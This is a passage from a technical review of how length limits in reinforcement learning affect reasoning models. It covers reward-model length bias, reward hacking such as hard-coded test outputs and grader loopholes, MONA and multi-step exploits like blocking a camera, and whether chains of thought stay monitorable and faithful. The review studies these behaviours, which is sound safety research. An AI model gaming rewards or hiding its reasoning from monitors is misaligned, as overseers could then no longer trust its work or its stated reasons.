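While training *MiniMax-M1*, MiniMax encountered a length bias in its generative reward model, a language model that judges responses. Programs could check *MiniMax-M1*'s work in mathematics and code, but the company used the reward model for about 25,000 other training examples. Some of these had a known answer that could be worded in many ways, and the reward model used a five-point scale to grade how well a response agreed with that answer. For examples with no correct answer, such as creative writing, it compared each response with a reference answer and scored it −1 if worse, 0 if about the same and 1 if better.

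The reward model favored longer responses regardless of the quality of their reasoning. GRPO-style training can amplify this bias. If two responses are equally good but the longer one is more likely to beat the reference answer, the longer one gets a higher advantage on average. The next group of responses is then slightly longer, and the cycle repeats. This pressure weakens only when nearly every response beats the reference answer or when responses reach the length limit.

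MiniMax first tried to fix the reward model before using it. The company trained it on responses with a wider range of lengths, sources and quality, added examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and refined its architecture. The bias still often reappeared during reinforcement learning, probably because tests before training use a fixed set of responses, while the model in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

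*MiniMax-M1* describes checking throughout training whether responses were getting longer and earning more reward without completing more tasks or reasoning in more depth. When the team detected this, they immediately recalibrated the reward model. They also shaped, clipped and normalized the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores. They began training with only the tasks that programs could check, then gradually mixed in the others.

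The report gives no figures for the size of the bias, the threshold for intervening or the number of recalibrations. It is good evidence that checks before training can miss a length bias, but does not show how well the monitoring worked. This bias also differs from the garbled text that appeared when MiniMax raised the limit, which the company traced to penalties on long failed responses. A lower limit would have capped the padding in both cases, but the reward model would still have given the highest scores to the longest responses that fit.

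### Rewards for length

A developer can try to prevent very short responses by rewarding length directly, but models exploit that reward too. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a model that answered questions about charts received more reward for longer reasoning. In some runs, it padded its reasoning with line breaks or repeated text, and training could collapse without recovering. The developers changed the reward to give half the bonus starting at 100 tokens and the full bonus above a higher threshold. They also gave no reward to responses with more than five line breaks in a row, though this rule blocks only filler made of line breaks.

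*LenGuard-GPC* (Tao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a staged length guard for a model that compares several images of the same scene. Its stages are ranges of response length, not periods of training. The main reward already favoured short responses. At each token, the system measured how far the model's predictions differed from those it would have made with an extra hint in the prompt. It subtracted the sum of these differences from the reward, so each additional token tended to lower the reward.

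A flat bonus for reaching a minimum length would counteract this. But Tao and colleagues expected responses to cluster at the first length that earned the bonus, with just enough reasoning to qualify. Their bonus therefore keeps rising after that point. For a response of *n* tokens, it is

$$r_{\text{len}}(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & n < 160 \text{ or } n > 768 \\ 0.25 + 0.05\,\dfrac{n-160}{200} & 160 \le n \le 360 \\ 0.30 & 360 < n \le 768 \end{cases}$$

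Between 160 and 360 tokens, each extra token adds 0.00025 to the bonus. The penalty is 0.005 times the sum of the per-token differences, so if the bonus has a weight of 1, an extra token raises the total reward when its difference is below 0.05. The model therefore gains from longer reasoning only while it stays close to what it would have written with the hint.

The rising section of the length bonus weakens the incentive to stop at 160 tokens but does not remove it, because a response of that length already earns five sixths of the maximum bonus. Adding the length bonus raised the model's score on MMSI-Bench, a test of reasoning across several images, from 33.5% to 36.1%. No run used a flat bonus, so the predicted clustering remains untested.

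The trained model's responses averaged 262 tokens on MMSI-Bench but only 122 on ViewSpatial-Bench, which includes easier questions about single images. Since 122 tokens is below the first rewarded length, a typical ViewSpatial-Bench response would have earned no bonus in training. The model's accuracy on that benchmark was still 2.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Evidently, the model could do well on easier questions without reaching the minimum length that the guard was meant to encourage.

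### Whether starting short keeps exploits out

One argument for a short first stage is that it leaves no room for long exploits. A model cannot pad a response to 30k tokens when *T* is 8k. Some exploits do need length. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), meaningless text earned an extreme score from a reward model only after it had grown long.

Large tasks also seem to leave more room for exploitation. *SpecBench* (2026) compared how severely coding agents exploited their tests with the size of a reference solution. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. But the overall trend was loose (*R*² = 0.21), and the study varied task size, not the token limit. *SpecBench* attributes the trend mainly to the growing number of parts that have to work together, and a short token limit would not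 make such a program easier to test.

Many exploits are short. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) put loopholes into mathematics and coding tasks and trained models until they exploited them. In one version, the checker accepted any negative number, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of their answer. In another, the grader accepted any program containing the word "else", and the smallest model stopped writing a chain of thought. When Wang and colleagues cut off the reasoning early and forced an answer, models that used a loophole could often earn the reward after only a small part of their usual reasoning. These results show that an exploit can take much less text than a solution, but not how common such flaws are in ordinary training, because the researchers designed the loopholes themselves.

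A tight limit can make a short exploit more attractive. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one short exploit, four honest solutions of 10k tokens and three short wrong answers. The advantages under GRPO are:

| Rollouts | *T* = 8k | *T* = 16k |
|---|---|---|
| One exploit | +2.65 | +0.77 |
| Four honest solutions | −0.38 | +0.77 |
| Three wrong answers | −0.38 | −1.29 |

With an 8k-token limit, only the exploit succeeds, so the update encourages it more than three times as strongly as with a 16k limit and discourages the honest solutions. A short limit therefore protects against an exploit only if the exploit needs more tokens than an honest solution.

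No published experiment appears to compare how often models exploit code tests or graders at different length limits, or before and after a developer raises the limit. The closest observation comes from Wu, Li and colleagues, who noticed occasional exploitation in the later stages of reinforcement learning but did not link it to a change in the limit.

They also inspected 700 responses from the finished model by hand and found exploits in 60. In 56 of these, the model had hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and in the other four it gave a constant or otherwise trivial answer. Of the 60, 59 failed every hidden test, so the exploits added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score. Such code could still earn some reward in training, where the reward was the share of tests passed. The count covers only the finished model, so it does not show how much of this behavior came from reinforcement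 learning.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to put the loopholes from Wang and colleagues into a training set, train the same model with an 8k limit, a 32k limit and staged limits, and count the exploits at each checkpoint.

### Habits that carry into the next stage

Even if a short stage prevents some exploits, it may teach others that persist. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so a model that has learned to hard-code test outputs at 8k will still do so when the limit rises. If the exploit succeeds in every rollout for a problem, all the advantages are zero and the update does not discourage it. Once longer, legitimate solutions fit, they earn the same reward as the exploit, so training still does not favor them. Discarding problems that the model always solves, as Skywork does between stages, would remove these problems from training without correcting the behavior.

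*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some support for this argument. The study tested models before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, and measured what share of the programs that passed the visible tests had cheated. Models that had learned to exploit the study's training environment also cheated on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode. Cheating was less common on LeetCode, which the researchers attribute to the exploits being harder to carry out. The study did not test whether cheating persists when the length limit changes, although raising the limit changes the problem less than switching to a new task does.

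Habits that earn reward only because the limit is tight are more likely to fade when developers raise it, as the quick gains at Skywork and NVIDIA after the 8k stage suggest. Guessing early loses its advantage when the model has time to finish, but hard-coding earns reward at any limit. Developers can therefore expect some recovery from rushed reasoning, but they have to fix a faulty checker separately.

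### Why a short limit is not myopic optimization

The idea that short training prevents exploitation resembles Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). MONA is meant to stop agents from learning multi-step exploits, in which an early action sets up a later reward.

In one experiment with the training method MONA, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too simple, which made the second step easy. Its training reward was high, but its code did poorly on separate, better tests. MONA trains each step only on that step's own reward, plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must not base this judgment on what happens afterwards. With MONA, the model gained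 nothing from making its tests easy, and its final code was better.

Leaving out clipping and baselines, the two methods update the model as follows:

$$\text{Length limit:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[A(y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\big(r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big]$$

In the first expression, one advantage *A*(*y*), based on the final answer, multiplies the term for every token. The first token of a response therefore gets credit for an answer that comes 8,000 tokens later. Lowering *T* from 32k to 8k shortens the response, but the final reward still trains all of it. In the second expression, *i* counts steps, *r*ᵢᴵ is the immediate reward for action *a*ᵢ in situation *s*ᵢ, and *r*ᵢᴬ is the overseer's approval. The term for each step includes no reward from later steps.

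Farquhar and colleagues define a step in MONA as ending when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. A chain of thought without tool calls is therefore a single step, whether it runs to 8k or 64k tokens. MONA does not prevent exploits within a step, such as hard-coded test outputs. On a mathematics problem with one response and one reward, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning unless the developer added an approval reward.

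Turn limits for agents are closer to MONA, because each turn is a step. In a simple grid world, Farquhar and colleagues placed a camera that ended the task when it detected a block falling into a hole. An agent could earn extra reward by blocking the camera's view and pushing in two blocks. The agent was more likely to learn this exploit when it optimized over more future steps. A low enough turn limit could also prevent the exploit, because it takes more moves than the intended solution. But the limit would also prevent legitimate work that takes as many moves, and it would not help in the programming experiment, where the exploit and the intended solution both take two steps.

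An agent trained with MONA cannot learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, but they advise making each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. A short length limit could help by leaving less text to review.

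## Effects on how readable and monitorable the reasoning is

Developers read chains of thought, usually with the help of a second model, to catch behavior that the final answer does not reveal. A short length limit gives them less text to review, but it may also remove the text they need. Judging how a limit affects this monitoring requires distinguishing four properties of the text.

### Length, legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

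Length is the number of tokens in the reasoning text. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is whether a reader can tell from the text what the model is doing, for example whether it is following a user's hint.

Suppose a model picks option B because the user mentioned that a professor favors it. A ten-line derivation of B that omits the professor is short and readable, but it is unfaithful because it hides the influence. The note "prof says B, go B" is clipped but faithful and easy to monitor. A 20k-token response that mentions the professor once, among dozens of repeated checks, may be faithful, but a monitor could miss the remark.

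Researchers have not agreed on how to measure legibility. Some ask people or a judge model whether they can follow the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead give the start of a response to a weaker model and check whether it can finish the problem.

For faithfulness, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use normalized simulatability gain (NSG). A predictor model sees one question with the tested model's answer, and guesses what that model will answer to a similar question. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*₀ without the chain of thought and *a*₁ with it, then

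$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

A rise from 70% to 80% gives an NSG of 33%, because the reasoning removed a third of the predictor's errors.

The usual measure of monitorability, g-mean², comes from OpenAI. Researchers add a misleading hint to a question and ask a monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. In the version that Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, use,

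$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\!\Big(\frac{\text{TPR}}{e},\,1\Big)\sqrt{\text{TNR}_0\,\text{TNR}_1}, \qquad e = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of responses that give the hinted answer with and without the hint. TPR is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. TNR₀ is the share of responses it does not flag when there is no hint, and TNR₁ is the same share among responses produced with the hint that do not follow it. Dividing by *e* adjusts for responses that would have given the hinted answer anyway. If the hint raises that answer's share from 10% to 50%, *e* is 0.8. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores (0.6 / 0.8) × 0.9, or about 0.68.

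### What short and long limits could do to the text

Under a short limit, a model gains by leaving out anything that does not help it reach the answer. This includes statements that it followed a hint and full explanations of steps it can perform without writing them down. The content-moderation model whose explanations shrank to a single word is an extreme case.

The model can also keep every step but abbreviate it. *ORION* (2025) describes a model that learned a compact, symbolic style through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. With a limit of 4k or 8k tokens, it drifted back to its original wordy style, while other limits preserved the compact one. The researchers attribute the reversion to large budgets, so the limits that preserved the compact style were presumably tighter.

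If more of the reasoning happens without words, monitoring becomes harder but not necessarily impossible. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines models that reason in internal numerical states instead of text. It concludes that monitorability depends more on the structure of the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written out. A reader who has only the text would not have that access.

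A short limit could also make important remarks easier to find, because it discourages loops and abandoned detours. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model can admit a user's influence in one sentence but may need thousands of tokens to explain a complex medical diagnosis. A limit should therefore damage explanations of complicated decisions before it affects simple admissions.

A long limit gives the model room to write out each step, but also room to repeat itself. Long limits often go with long training, during which the model's language can drift from ordinary usage. MiniMax saw garbled text late in training at each limit, which shows that legibility can collapse within a staged schedule.

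### OpenAI's results on length and training

The broadest study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025), found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models had not materially reduced monitorability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more total compute.

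The result on length came from changing how long models reasoned when answering, not from changing *T* during training. A model given more room to think on a question may well write down more of what a monitor needs, but we can't infer from this what a model will write down when training rewards it for finishing early.

Xiong and colleagues describe the findings on reinforcement learning less favorably, saying that monitorability often rises early and then stalls or declines. Both descriptions can be true, since a model may lose part of an early gain and still end no less monitorable than it began.

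They saw this pattern in their own runs, which trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B for 800 steps on several kinds of data. With mathematics alone, the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps gained 0.11 in g-mean² on average, and later training fell 0.04 short of that peak. With all the data combined, the early gain was 0.15, and later training added a further 0.09. Choosing the best early checkpoint partly selects for luck, which exaggerates the contrast between the two phases. Still, anyone who trains on mathematics for thousands of steps in a staged run should not expect monitorability to keep rising.

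### Monitorability after training at 4k, 6k and 8k

Xiong and colleagues also ran the closest available test of the length limit itself. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on the same mathematics problems with three values of *T*, then measured g-mean² on four kinds of questions:

| *T* | Average | Mathematics | Code | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
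| 6,144 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 8,192 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The tightest limit produced the most monitorable model, mainly because of its results on mathematics and code. The researchers suggest that longer training responses encourage diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor. OpenAI's result on length might lead one to expect the opposite, but the two studies changed different things.

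Another of their experiments makes the result more surprising. Training on hard problems gave an average g-mean² of only 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones, and they attribute the difference to rarer rewards on hard problems. A tight length limit also makes rewards rarer, so it should have lowered monitorability too. Either the benefit of concise text outweighed this effect, or rewards at 4k were still frequent enough to avoid it.

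The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one small model, with no repeated runs or margins of error. The tests also allowed at most 8,192 tokens per response, so the model trained at that limit may have had more of its responses cut off. All three runs kept *T* constant, so the experiment does not show what happens when *T* increases from 4k to 8k during training.

A high score may not mean that the reasoning produced the answer, either. In checkpoints with higher g-mean², the answer tended to attend less to the reasoning and more to the prompt. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well by mentioning whatever is in the prompt, without relying on its reasoning.

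### A hard limit compared with length rewards

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 past competition problems with three methods: ThinkPrune's hard limit, a length target in the prompt with a penalty for departing from it, and a reward for correct responses that were shorter than others in their group. They tried three different length targets, which made 15 combinations of model and setting.

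Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15. They give these examples:

| Model and method | Change in reasoning length | NSG before | NSG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, hard limit | −42% | 29.8% | Not reduced |
| Olmo3-7B, hard limit | −29% | 38.4% | Not reduced |
| Qwen3-8B, group length reward | −65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, group length reward | −75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, length target | About −70% | 38.4% | About 21% |

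The hard limit preserved faithfulness in at least two of the three models, a better record than the overall count suggests. It also shortened the reasoning less, which may explain the difference.

Most of the lost faithfulness came from inconsistent answers rather than missing explanations. If a model answers the same question differently on different attempts, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Across the 15 combinations, changes in NSG correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and more weakly with changes in length (0.46).

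In one test, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records. Before training, it relied mainly on glucose levels, and its reasoning made this clear. After training with a medium length target, its explanation still named glucose as the main risk factor and would have seemed as plausible to a reader as before, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5% and NSG from 76.7% to 11.8%.

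Monitorability declined less than readability. The researchers tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of a user's preferences, or of a misleading remark added to a medical question. The trained models acknowledged these influences about as often as the original models did, except after very heavy compression. The decline in monitorability depended on how much the reasoning had shortened relative to the original model's, not on its absolute length, so no single token count is safe for every model.

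Luc Feron and a co-author (2026), in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, report an improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with the reward

$$R = \text{accuracy}\times\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where *z* is how far a correct response's length lies from the average for its group, in standard deviations, σ turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They then counted how often a model that switched to a hinted answer gave the hint as a reason. This share rose roughly in line with the reduction in length.

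Part of the increase in candor could have come from the trained model producing more responses of the lengths at which the original model was already candid. But the trained model was more candid even among responses of equal length. For the most heavily penalized Qwen checkpoint, about 59% of the increase remained after adjusting for length. The authors have no explanation for the remaining increase.

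An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found that length penalties reduced faithfulness. It counted responses as faithful if they mentioned words such as "professor". Feron and the co-author required the reasoning to depend on the hint, so they did not count "the professor says A, but I should think for myself". When they applied this stricter rule to the earlier paper's models, faithfulness rose with the penalty, which reversed the earlier conclusion.

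Their definition of faithfulness is close to Lewis-Lim and colleagues' definition of monitorability, so the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. One found that acknowledgements of hints mostly survived compression, and the other found that they became more common. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no consistent effect of length penalties on monitorability after controlling for accuracy.

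The most compressed model in the study by Feron and a co-author did not mention every shortcut in its chain of thought. When asked to move one method out of a block of code and return the whole file, it often stopped before copying the remaining methods, and a judge that read the chain of thought could not detect this unstated decision.

### Reasoning that has little effect on the answer

Chains of thought can lose their connection to the answer even when nobody tries to shorten them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks with rewards based on the answer. They stopped the reasoning after each token and checked how likely the model already was to give its final answer:

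$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\operatorname{JS}(p_k, p_n)$$

Here *n* is the length of the reasoning, *p*ₖ is the probability of the final answer after *k* tokens, and JS measures how much two probabilities differ. A value near zero means the model's answer was fixed before it began to reason.

The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 17, it became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so there was little real reasoning for a monitor to read. Longer reasoning tended to go with higher scores on both measures.

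Comparisons of CIR across length limits need care. Suppose a model reaches its answer after 2k tokens and then writes another 6k tokens of checks that change nothing. Cutting the checks would raise CIR fourfold, even though the model would still find the answer in the same way.

Roytburg and colleagues compared 84,396 responses from 12 open models and found further reason to doubt that concise text is easier to oversee. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote fairly concise responses with little repetition but ranked eleventh for how well a weaker model could continue from them. Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote long, repetitive responses and ranked first. Longer reasoning was generally more useful to the weaker models, but length did not fully explain the ranking.

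This usefulness also predicted how well a weak monitor could spot errors in mathematics. On problems that most of the models got wrong, the monitor's F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.47 for gpt-oss-120b. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. These comparisons are between different models, so training differences other than length may explain the results.

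### Illegible text and drift over long training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), Sullivan and Koller note that a penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found that frontier models sometimes write apparently meaningless passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, so the models apparently made some use of them.

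Sullivan and Koller explain why this can happen. Supervised fine-tuning compares the model's reasoning with written examples, which limits how far it can stray. A reward for correct answers places no such constraint on the reasoning. They define drift as the average divergence between human language and the model's output:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

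They prove that training on outcome rewards allows this quantity to grow without bound for any maximum reasoning length, so a short limit does not rule out drift.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and infer that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. The theorem gives only limited support for this inference, because their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that becomes certain of the right answer counts as drifting even if its reasoning stays in plain English. They acknowledge this, but argue that on problems humans cannot solve, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so if the model answered correctly, its words would no longer mean what they seem to.

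In those experiments, drift appeared on novel tasks, where the starting model lacked the required ability. Separate runs on the same data developed different language habits. Developers using staged schedules often introduce harder problems when they raise *T*, so if the text becomes stranger after a switch, the harder problems may be the cause rather than the longer limit.

### Why this evidence transfers only partly to staged limits

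No published study appears to have measured legibility, faithfulness or monitorability before and after a developer raised the length limit. The evidence comes mostly from studies of length rewards, single fixed limits and settings that change how long a trained model thinks.

Unlike a hard limit, length rewards also act on responses that already fit within *T*, so they can compress reasoning on easy questions much further. The worst results for faithfulness came from such methods. But a tight first stage can also compress reasoning a lot. Skywork's first stage shortened responses by more than half, a larger reduction than either hard limit produced in the table from Lewis-Lim and colleagues.

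Effort settings and prompts don't change the model's weights, so a shorter response may show only that the model stopped sooner, as Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out. To separate stopping sooner from a change in the reasoning itself, they compare runs on the same question at matched lengths. Training under a limit can change both when the model stops and how it reasons. In the budget internalization study, forcing a trained model to continue did not restore its accuracy.

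A staged schedule also ends with a higher length limit than it began with. Responses lengthen again after the limit rises, and *ORION*'s results suggest that a compact style can fade under a looser limit. Damage measured at the end of an 8k stage might therefore disappear by the end of a 24k stage. It might also persist, since nothing in the reward requires the model to resume writing down steps it has learned to skip.

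### Using the schedule to control legibility

A developer who wanted to use the limit as a control would need to test the checkpoints on both sides of each switch, with the same questions, evaluation limit and monitor:

| Property | Measurement | Possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Average tokens, truncation rate and share of repeated text | A few loops can dominate the average |
| Legibility | Ratings by people, and a weaker model's success in continuing the text | The reader may be able to solve the problem unaided |
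| Faithfulness | NSG, with consistency over repeated attempts | Erratic answers lower NSG whatever the text contains |
| Monitorability | g-mean² with several kinds of hints | Too few answers may follow the hint |

The developer would also need a second run that stays at the old limit for the same number of steps on the same problems. Otherwise, changes from longer training or harder data would look like effects of the limit. Comparing responses of similar length would help show whether the writing itself had changed or only its length.

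Such tests need many samples. The gap between 4k and 8k in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues was 0.07. If g-mean² behaved like a simple percentage, each checkpoint would need about 350 responses that followed the hint for the 95% margin of error to be as small as that gap. If one response in ten follows the hint, that requires about 3,500 responses in total per checkpoint.

Keeping the limit low to make reasoning easier to monitor could reduce accuracy a lot. Xiong and colleagues found that their longer limits improved average task performance by less than two points, but many of their tests stopped at 8,192 tokens, where a model trained at 4k has little disadvantage. In the budget internalization study, Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score at 64k fell by almost 25 points after training at 8k.

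Ending with a moderately short limit after training at a higher one looks less risky. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that accuracy in mathematics and code peaks at an intermediate response length, so removing some text may not reduce accuracy. The hard-limit results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that cuts of 30 to 40% can leave faithfulness intact. The risk is greater for a developer who plans to sample many answers and take the most common one, because the accuracy of that answer kept improving with length.

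Other methods target the reasoning more directly. Xiong and colleagues followed 600 steps of general training with 600 steps on instruction-following problems. Peak g-mean² was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without instruction-following data. These gains of 0.10 and 0.15 are larger than the 0.07 from the tighter limit, though the final stage also added training steps.

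Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues obtained more informative reasoning by fine-tuning on as few as 64 worked examples before reinforcement learning. They also did so by adding a reward for causal importance or for reasoning that a second model could verify. Accuracy stayed about the same with the added rewards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability itself a training objective.

One advantage of the schedule over putting a monitor into the reward is that a length limit gives the model no incentive to deceive a monitor. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained against a monitor became harder to monitor because they learned to satisfy it without changing their behavior. Choosing a schedule by its monitorability score adds only slight pressure to do the same, provided that the developer holds back some tests when choosing. For now, the limit is better suited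 to removing repetition than to making a model candid, and a developer who needs candor should train and test for it separately.
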